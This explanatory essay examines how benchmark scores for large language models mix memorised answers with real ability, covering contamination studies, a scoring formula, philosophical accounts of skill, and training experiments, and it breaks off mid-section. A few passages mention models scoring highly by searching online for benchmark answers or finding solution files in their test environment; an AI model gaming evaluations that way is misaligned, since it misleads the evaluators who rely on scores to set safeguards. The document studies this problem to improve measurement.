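# Separating knowledge gains from capability gains in model evaluations

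## Three ways a model can reach a right answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a large collection of writing. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. When a new model scores higher than its predecessor, part of the rise may be a knowledge gain, meaning that the model has more stored or retrieved information to draw on. Part may be a capability gain, meaning that the model does better on questions whose answers it has never encountered. Unlike stored answers, which help with the questions they belong to, greater ability carries over to problems that nobody has written down yet.

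Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they use capability tests, among other tools, to manage risk. Some of these frameworks name tripwire capabilities. Once a model has one, the developer must take agreed safety measures, so misreading a test score can lead to the wrong safeguards.

### One question from an arithmetic test

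In the first problem of GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes every day.

A model can calculate the answer by subtracting 3 and 4 from 16 to get 9 eggs, then multiplying by $2 to get $18. If it has a search engine, it can look the answer up, since GSM8K is public and comes with solutions. Or it can recall the answer if the question and its solution were in its training text. In each case, the model outputs "18" and gets the same score.

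Recall of this kind does happen. Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave the egg question, preceded by a few solved examples, to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The model got the two lines of arithmetic right, then wrote out GSM8K's second test question, about the fibre needed for a robe, and its third, about a man who buys a house to resell it, each with a worked solution. Neither question was in the input. Over the whole test set, the model recited 80.1% of the questions and their final answers word for word.

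We cannot tell from the model's arithmetic whether it recalled the 18 dollars or calculated it, because the model also reproduced the arithmetic for questions it had not been asked.

### How answers get into a model

Developers build a model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, which just continues whatever text it receives. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is a base model, which is why it ran on into the next question. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. Both stages change the same weights,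 and neither records which text a given fact or skill came from.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. It can occur at either stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two NVIDIA models, describes how the developers searched their post-training data for material related to 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These samples made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total. Such cleaning is hard to complete. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain after the exact copies are removed, and may still point towards the answer.

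A model can also look up the answer during the test. In a closed-book test it has only its weights, so it must recall the answer or work it out. In an open-book test it also has documents or a search engine. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, lists searching online for benchmark answers as one way a model can score highly without solving the task. It advises evaluators to switch off internet access where the task does not need it.

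*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. The paper separates answers seen in training from answers found during the test because they need different remedies. Holding back a test set keeps its questions out of the training data, but it doesn't stop a model from finding the solution file in its test environment. To catch that, the evaluator has to read the record of each run.

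They add that earlier access invalidates a score only if it lets the system earn the score by some means other than the claimed ability. A question about the boiling point of ethanol is supposed to reward recall, but the egg question is not.

### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

"Recalled" and "worked out" are loose terms. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of both and adds a third category between them.

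They define memorisation as reproducing or retrieving a sequence of tokens from earlier text almost exactly. It typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person who had never met the term could hardly derive.

Comprehension is factual association between tokens that holds up under paraphrase and minor alterations. For example, one question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and asks whether he should choose a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment or a roadblock. A model can answer correctly by linking "people" to "populated", without a chain of steps.

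Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect those in the question to those in the answer. Nwadike and colleagues write it as a sequence of states. The system computes s₁ = f₁(x) from an input x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until a state passes a test for having reached the goal. A process with several steps counts as reasoning in this sense only if the result so far determines both which step comes next and when to stop.

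A competition problem in their collection shows the difference. Someone splits the letters A to L at random into six pairs, writes each pair as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and lists the words alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The question doesn't mention any cases, so a solver has to discover that the last word contains G only if it begins with G or is FG. The first case covers 1,800 of the 10,395 possible pairings and the second covers 120, so the probability is 128/693.

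By this standard, even a model that has never seen the egg question may not need reasoning to answer it. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three GSM8K-type problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to search for a solution to its fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st, which is comprehension. Comprehension is therefore hard to classify as either knowledge or capability, because it extends to unseen questions, as a capability must, but relies on stored associations. Some critics doubt that knowledge and capability can be separated at all.

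Their remedy is to mark the intermediate steps as well as the answer. They concede that the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer, so they propose altering a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. ERNIE's recited solutions are a good reason to require this check.

### The arithmetic of a mixed score

For a closed-book test, a simple model captures the basic difficulty. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions and always gets those right, and solves the remaining questions at a rate g. Its score is

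S = m + (1 − m)g

On a test of 100 questions, a model with m = 0.2 and g = 0.5 recalls 20 answers and works out half of the other 80, for a score of 60%. A successor that scores 80% may have memorised 60 answers and still work out half of the rest, or it may have memorised only 20 and work out three quarters of the rest.

| | m | g | Recalled | Worked out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
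| More memorised | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| More able | 0.2 | 0.75 | 20 | 60 | 80% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.75 | 60 | 30 | 90% |

An evaluator can't tell the two 80% models apart by their scores alone. If the evaluator knew m, they could calculate g = (S − m)/(1 − m). The alternative is to find questions for which m is zero.

In the last row of the table, the two changes together add 30 points, although each alone adds 20, because greater ability doesn't help on a question the model would have recalled anyway. The split between knowledge and capability gains depends on which change is counted first. If memorisation is first, it accounts for 20 points and ability for 10; if ability is first, the figures swap. Memorisation also hides progress, since the same improvement in g adds 20 points for a model with m = 0.2 but 10 for a model with m = 0.6.

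The formula wrongly assumes that a model always answers memorised questions correctly. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz, which found that a model can store a test item without exploiting it. Figures from Qin and colleagues allow a rough measurement. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 34.6% of the items complete with the correct answer. It scored 59.2% on the test as normally run, and 32.8% when the researchers marked every recited item wrong. The recited items contributed 26.3 points out of a possible 34.6, so the model got about 76% of them right, compared with about 50% of the others. With m = 0.346 and g = 0.50, the formula predicts a score of 67%, which is eight points too high.

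The same calculation for GSM8K shows that a model can be heavily contaminated and still have real ability. The model scored 91.2%, or 17.2% with the recited items marked wrong, but it solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, not far below its 92% on those it had. The 17.2% is therefore a lower bound on its skill, not an estimate of it. The 86% may be too high, because the model may have memorised questions that the researchers' probe did not detect.

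The second assumption is that memorisation is unrelated to difficulty. This may not hold, because easy items are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, while hard ones written by specialists circulate less (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). Suppose that half of a 100-question test is easy and half hard, and that a model unaided would solve 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If it has memorised 40 of the easy questions, it gets those 40 right, plus 8 of the 10 remaining easy ones and 10 of the 50 hard ones, for a total of 58. An evaluator who knew that m was 0.4 and applied the formula would put g at 0.3, below the model's true rate of 0.5. If the memorised questions were mostly hard ones, the formula would overestimate g.

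### Medical tests, sorted by kind of question

Even without contamination, a score can combine knowledge and capability, because some questions test recall and others test reasoning. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions of 11 widely used biomedical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% need multi-step reasoning. A typical knowledge question asks which element causes a certain disease when it poisons livestock. A typical reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor, gives his vital signs and the state of his pupils, and asks for the best treatment.

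The study's 2025 preprint, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, describes the method. The researchers took a benchmark whose questions experts had already labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" and trained a small language model to predict the label. The model agreed with the labels on 81% of the 100 questions held back from training. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently agreed on 79%, so the distinction is unclear even to people. A classifier that used only question length reached 72%.

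Applied to all 12,609 questions, the classifier marked 4,138 as reasoning-heavy. The share varies enormously from test to test:

| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (medical part) | 390 | 3.8% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedBullets (4 options) | 308 | 97.7% |

The overall figure of 32.8% thus depends heavily on the mix of tests, and MedMCQA alone supplies a third of the questions. Two models with the same average across these tests could have different strengths. Models consistently did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. For example, HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 56.9% on knowledge and 44.8% on reasoning.

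This sorting groups questions by what is needed to answer them, whereas m in the formula counts what a particular model has stored. A reasoning-heavy question tests memory for any model that trained on it, and a model may answer a knowledge-heavy question it has never seen by using facts from a textbook.

When Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 23,000 medical questions with worked reasoning, its score rose by 12.1 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 11.1 points on reasoning-heavy ones. About 70% of the overall gain came from the knowledge-heavy questions, but mainly because there are twice as many of them. These results give only limited support to their suggestion that better factual recall drives most of the gains on these benchmarks.

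Retrieval also makes it harder to separate knowledge gains from reasoning gains. In another trial, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and added two similar solved questions to its prompt. Compared with telling the model to think step by step, the best version raised the knowledge score by 0.4 points and the reasoning score by 2.8. The retrieved text contained worked reasoning as well as facts, so the model may have reused a method from it.

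## Can knowledge and capability be separated in principle?

The question of whether a score reflects knowledge or capability can mean three things. The first is whether the model recalled a particular answer. The second is how much of a newer model's gain over an older one comes from extra information. The third is whether a model has a lasting capability that doesn't depend on the particular facts and answers it has stored.

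The answers can differ. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base may well have recalled the 18 dollars in the egg question, but it can also do arithmetic word problems, since it solved most of the GSM8K questions it had not recited. The question about score increases may not have a single answer, because the split depends on whether the evaluator counts memorisation or ability first, and no further facts about the two models would settle that order.

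### Knowing how and knowing that

The best-known philosophical version of the distinction comes from Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowing-that" to mean considering propositions that guide action, such as recipes, and "knowing-how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without considering them.

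Ryle argued against the idea that intelligent action always begins with consulting a rule. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A cook has to pick the right recipe and notice when each step applies. If doing that well required consulting a second rule, and consulting the second well required a third, and so on, the cook would never start cooking. Some ability must therefore work without consulting a rule first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct this argument. If the argument works, it also applies to language models, because a store of statements does nothing until some process selects one and uses it. Even reciting an answer requires a process that matches the question to the stored text.

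Ryle also distinguished skill from mere habit, and Bäckström and Gustafsson, in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, read this as a difference of category rather than degree. This distinction may fit benchmarks better than his more famous one between knowing how and knowing that. A child drilled to say "eighteen" whenever anyone mentions Janet's ducks has learned little factual knowledge and no arithmetic.

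*Knowing how* (Williamson and Stanley, 2001) argues, in reply to Ryle, that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. On its analysis, quoted in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008), Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation". Without the last condition, Hannah could count as knowing how to ride just by watching a cyclist and correctly thinking, "that is a way for me to ride". So the analysis still needs a condition to distinguish the rider from the spectator, and evaluators care about that distinction. They don't need to decide whether an ability is a kind of knowledge, as long as they can find out whether the model has it.

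Stored procedures are harder to classify as either knowledge or capability. The 90 positive two-digit integers form 8,100 ordered pairs. Suppose one model has stored the sum of every pair, and another has stored the school rule of adding the units, carrying if necessary, and adding the tens. The rule appeared in the second model's training data and the model can state it, so it is knowledge. If the model can also apply the rule, it can correctly add pairs that were not in its training data, so the rule is also at least part of a capability. It seems pointless to ask which one the rule really is. The useful difference between the models is that each stored sum helps with only one problem, while the rule helps with all of them.

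### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using only a lookup table. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party's replies always make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. Each time the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far and types the next sentence from one of them.

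Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliant games are no evidence that Jones is a brilliant player. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The same could be said of ERNIE's recitations, because whoever wrote the GSM8K solutions had already done the arithmetic.

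One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. That reply is fair, but evaluators test real computers with finite storage, so the table's size matters to them. The larger the space of possible questions, the less a table can explain success on questions drawn from it at random. A table of sums for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, while a table of answers to the GSM8K test set would need only 1,319.

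Block also mentions a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with a set of conversational tricks and might do as well as most people. Such a hybrid is a more realistic worry than the full table because it would also get some unseen questions right. Only questions on which the tricks fail would expose it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Behavioural tests may be enough if this is correct, but if Block is right, some of the evidence has to come from inside the model or from its training data.

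### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory of human intelligence separates fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the skills and knowledge already acquired. Researchers now run factor analyses on model scores to look for similar groupings. But Cattell's distinction differs from the one between knowledge and capability. An accountant's trained skill is crystallised, yet an evaluator would call it a capability because the accountant can apply it to accounts they have never seen.

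Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition that rewards learning over acquired skill. He was worried that developers can "buy" skill with data. Consider a program that stores game situations together with good moves and, in a new situation, uses the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data it could master any video game, while its power to generalise stayed the same throughout. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

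(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the possible courses of training, weights each task by its value and then averages over tasks.

Skill is the performance that the system reaches on the task. Chollet measures the other three terms by comparing lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that does the task well enough, and suppose it is 1,000 bits long:

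- Priors are the share of those bits that the system's starting state already supplies. If it supplies 200, priors are 0.2.
- Experience is the share that training supplies, counting at each step only information that is relevant and new to the system. A slow learner that needs a lesson repeated has the repeats counted against it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from someone who has both the starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

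Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other learns more slowly and needs 0.8, so its result is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent on this task, even though their test scores are identical. A system trained on the test questions themselves faces no generalisation difficulty, so its result is 0 however high its test score.

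This is about as clean a separation as anyone has offered, but evaluators can't calculate it for a large language model, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task and, as Chollet acknowledges, fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks unknown to both the systems and their developers. He designed his ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, as an attempt at such a test.

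The formula also measures how efficiently a model learns, whereas people applying a safety framework need to know what the model can do. A model that needed a vast amount of data to become good at breaking into computer networks would score badly on Chollet's measure, but it could still break into networks. Chollet himself says that performance is the right measure when the task is the end goal. His definition of intelligence is also questioned by one speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), who accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that there is nothing more to it.

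### Why rare cases need memory

Chollet gives a small example in which storing data helps with a new case. A program is given two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but this rule mislabels a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

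Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved something much more general about classification, the task of assigning labels to examples. He defines memorisation by a comparison:

memorisation of an example = P(right label, trained with the example) − P(right label, trained without it)

A hypothetical program sorts photographs into "bird" and "not bird". Its 1,000 training photographs include one nightjar, a bird that looks like a piece of bark. The program labels that photograph correctly 90% of the time if trained with it, and 10% of the time if trained without it. Because of this 80-point difference, the program has memorised the label on Feldman's definition. But memorising it will probably also make the program more accurate on other photographs of nightjars, which might be one in every thousand it is given.

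Feldman argues that the program can't memorise only the useful oddities because it can't tell which they are. A single strange photograph may represent a kind that will turn up again, or it may be a one-off or a labelling mistake. To avoid missing the useful ones, the program has to memorise the useless ones too. When rare kinds together make up a large part of the data, which statisticians call a long tail, failing to memorise them raises the error rate substantially. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds, the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, and the program sees 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind. A program that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

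*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists two conditions for the theorem: rare groups must make up a sizeable share of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and the learner must be unable to distinguish unusual examples from noise. Privacy research provides some supporting evidence. Feldman cites image classifiers whose training method prevented them from memorising individual labels. They scored 98% and 82.7% on two standard tests, against 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained normally. However, the method also adds noise, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Feldman's results also concern labels, and do not show that a language model has to store whole passages word for word. Still, *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, calls it dated to equate memorisation with overfitting, which means fitting the training data so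 closely that performance on new data suffers.

This makes it hard to divide a score increase into knowledge gains and capability gains. The stored nightjar is extra information, so the improvement on other nightjars is a knowledge gain. It is also an improvement on unseen photographs, so it is a capability gain. Both labels can apply to the same points because the first refers to the cause, the extra information, and the second to the effect, better performance on unseen photographs.

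Feldman's definition does help with single answers, however. A developer can test whether a model answered the egg question from memory by retraining it without the question and checking whether it still gets 18. Training a large model twice is expensive, and the second run must leave out every copy and rewording of the question. If the data contained a hundred copies and the developer removed only one, the answer would probably stay the same, and the developer could wrongly conclude that memory played no part.

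Human expertise also combines knowledge with capability. The AI pioneer Allen Newell, whom Chollet quotes, listed perception, memory and study from books alongside reasoning and search as parts of playing chess. We don't usually discount a grandmaster's skill because it includes memorized openings. Chollet argues that we can infer more from a person's chess than from a machine's. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general abilities to learn it, while a program may rely on a shortcut that is useless for anything else.

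### What it takes to have a capability

Some definitions of capability depend only on success. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a question is within a model's capability if the probability of solving it exceeds a set threshold. The threshold excludes lucky guesses, but a securely memorised answer would pass. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Reciting one memorised answer wouldn't meet this requirement, but reciting the answers to a whole group of items might.

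*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adds a condition about why the model succeeds. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions. In the full definition, there must be at least one set of background conditions (the wording of the prompt, for example) under which the model reliably succeeds across a range of questions whenever it "tries".

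They suggest a behavioural test for the "trying" part. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the model gives the right sum but fails the first part of the test.

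Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has seen all the test vases before and memorised their labels, his perfect score shows only that he recognises them, not that he can detect forgeries. On this account, the source of success matters because of what it predicts about other vases. In a footnote, they accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries. They also allow for abilities tied to a setting. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has seen could sensibly employ him, and a contaminated model has a specific ability in any setting where it gets no new questions.

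By this reasoning, a table of all 8,100 two-digit sums gives a model the ability to add two-digit numbers, and Block's machine can hold an hour-long conversation even if it is no more intelligent than a toaster. That seems right for safety purposes. If a model can carry out every step of an attack, it makes little difference to the victim whether the model stored the steps or worked them out. The difference matters when a task goes beyond what the model has stored, and evaluators seldom know exactly where that limit is.

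Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards outputs that fail the "trying" test and measures success on the rest. Setting aside the GSM8K questions that ERNIE recited is a similar step, and leaves a success rate of about 86%. This probably discards too much, since a model may work out an answer that it could also have recited. Harding and Sharadin admit that it is unclear how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one, and that a purely behavioural test can't separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour.

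### Does possible contamination undermine every score?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines will never have general intelligence, and they reject rising benchmark scores as evidence to the contrary. Test questions reach training data by many indirect routes, and no method detects them reliably in all circumstances. They write that contamination therefore "can rarely be ruled out", which makes a score weaker evidence of a capability.

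Contamination weakens a score as evidence of capability, but how much depends on the amount of contamination. If a model gets 80 questions right on a 100-question test and has memorised at most 30 of them, it must have answered at least 50 of the other 70 correctly, or 71%. If it may have memorised 80, the score is compatible with no ability on the rest. An evaluator therefore needs an upper limit on memorisation, which is much easier to get than proof that there was none. For sums of random ten-digit numbers, the limit is practically zero, and evaluators can know this without inspecting the training data.

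Landgrebe and Smith say that a compromised benchmark can't establish that a model has a capability, but that this doesn't show the capability is absent. They also acknowledge that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist contamination. That progress is in tension with their prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed test material because they can't cope with sequences missing from their training data.

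Their second argument would hold even if every benchmark were clean. A test samples one range of situations, and a high score doesn't guarantee performance in others. This is true, and it is a reason to state which tasks and conditions a capability claim covers. But it also applies to Kevin and the grandmaster, and it doesn't show that they lack the abilities they have demonstrated.

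## Experiments that put test questions into the training data

Testing for memorisation under Feldman's definition requires retraining a model without a given question. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, but researchers can train smaller models and choose exactly which test questions go into the data. They usually train two matched models on the same text and add a known number of copies of a benchmark, called the dose, to one model's training data. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two models' benchmark scores is the effect of the dose.

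Researchers can also make the comparison inside a single model, by adding some questions to the training data and holding others back. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) subtracts the same gap in a clean model:

D = (exposed − held-out, contaminated model) − (exposed − held-out, clean model)

Suppose a contaminated model answers 70% of the exposed questions and 55% of the held-out ones, while its clean twin answers 52% and 50%. Then D = 15 − 2 = 13 points. The contaminated model also does 5 points better than its twin on the held-out questions. D excludes this rise because, although the leak caused it, the model can't have memorised questions it never saw.

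The paper repeats the comparison with five pairs of models, each with its own random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). The repetition matters because two runs on the same text rarely end with exactly the same score.

### A hundred copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) mixed copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into web text. They trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, using five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters and between 0 and 3,162 copies.

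They measured two things. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the model writes a correct final answer. Loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of the reference solution, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A lower loss means better prediction. For each dose *R*, they fitted a curve relating the loss to *C*, the amount of computation used in pretraining:

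L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The second term shrinks towards zero as computation grows, so E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches. For clean data the estimated floor was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% per token. With 316 copies of the test it was 0.0347, or about 97% per token. A single copy took almost all the models below the clean floor. If that floor is accurate, one copy lowered their loss more than any amount of extra training on the clean text could. But the floor is extrapolated from five small models and one collection of web text, and it assumes that the curve keeps the same shape however much computation is used.

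Accuracy hardly changed with up to 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. Loss can fall a long way before accuracy rises, because a partly memorized solution is rarely useful. A model that picks the right next token 90% of the time will complete a 100-token solution correctly about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time will succeed in 37% of attempts.

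The researchers then tested two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with only the numbers changed. On both versions, the accuracy of the models trained on the original problems fell to the level of the clean models, which solved at most two problems in 5,000 (0.04%), because the trained models had stored solutions and could not adapt them.

Leaked questions may also teach a model skills it can use on other problems. A model that can solve only two problems in 5,000 has almost no skill for a worked solution to improve, but one that already solved half of them might learn a technique from a leaked solution and use it on new numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation and real reasoning would interact in larger models in ways their experiments can't show. In their own models, fine-tuning on MATH's separate training questions improved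 the prediction of solutions to renumbered problems in 14 of 17 conditions, which hints at broader learning.

Random sampling also easily disrupted memorised solutions. At a temperature of 0, a model always outputs the most probable token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models that had seen 10 copies or fewer, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the same change cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

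If a model has the same risk *E* of departing from the memorised text at each token, its chance of completing *T* tokens is about e^(−ET). With E = 0.01, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. At very high doses, the model's predictions become more confident as it moves through the text, so the chance of finishing levels off instead of falling towards zero. A model that could do the mathematics would presumably recover from an unexpected word more easily than one reciting from memory.

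### Why a leak can fade

When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for longer on fresh text, the clean models became better at predicting MATH solutions and the heavily contaminated ones became worse. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had already studied in detail how the effect of contamination fades, using seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Within the same training run, they repeated some groups of questions more often than others and kept 10,000 questions out of the data.

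The researchers first had to remove near-duplicate questions, because leaking one would have given away the answer to the other. For example, one benchmark asked what waves transfer to a toy boat, and another asked what a wave transfers; the answer to both is energy. To check that the filtering had worked, the researchers compared a model trained without the leaked questions with one that had trained on them and scored over 97% on them. On held-out questions, the two models scored 41.9% and 42.2%, which is no measurable difference.

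They trained one set of models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the "Chinchilla" study of how to divide computation between model size and data. The dose had a large effect at this ratio:

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
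| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The held-out score is an estimate of g in the formula S = m + (1 − m)g. For the 774-million-parameter model, putting four copies of each test question in the training data raised the score as much as perfect recall of about 31% of the questions would.

But developers now train most models on far more text than this. In a second experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, and inserted the questions early in the run. The advantage on leaked questions peaked while the questions were being inserted, then shrank. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, it was gone, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. Fresh text seems to be essential for removing the advantage completely, because when the researchers instead repeated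 the same 100 million tokens, it levelled off above zero.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training raised its scores by an average of 17 points. Completing 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

Weight decay partly explains this forgetting. At each step, the training procedure shrinks every weight by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate multiplied by a fixed setting. If the fraction is 0.003%, only 5% of a step's direct contribution remains after 100,000 more steps. In the experiments, models lost their advantage on leaked questions faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues used the decay as a cautious estimate for training runs too large to repeat. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama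 3, with 405 billion parameters, the first 10%. The Llama figure relies on an assumed setting. The calculation also leaves out the influence of early data on later steps, and it doesn't show what Llama 3 retains from the other 90%.

*The Contamination Paradox* tries to explain why leaked test questions have a large effect in one experiment and a negligible effect in another. It proposes that memorisation depends on the model's number of parameters and on how much memorising the test reduces the training loss. The relevant measure of a leak's size is therefore the benchmark's share of the training tokens, not the number of copies. A hundred copies of MATH contain about 140 million tokens. That is 2% of the text used for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, but only 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta reportedly used for Llama 3.

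Differences in the benchmark's share of the training text account for much of the disagreement, but they can't explain all of it. Bordt and colleagues found that questions seen early in training had less effect than the rest, and that evenly spaced repeats had the most. In the run that reused 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking even though the benchmark's share of all the text processed kept falling.

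### Leaks that return after post-training

Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, and counted a question as forgotten once having seen it in training no longer helped the model answer it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) show in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that the effect of a leak can seem to disappear and still matter later. They continued pretraining four models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test questions and of MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. On GSM8K, the contaminated version scored higher than the clean one when it was trained on the questions, but the gap was close to zero by the end of the run.

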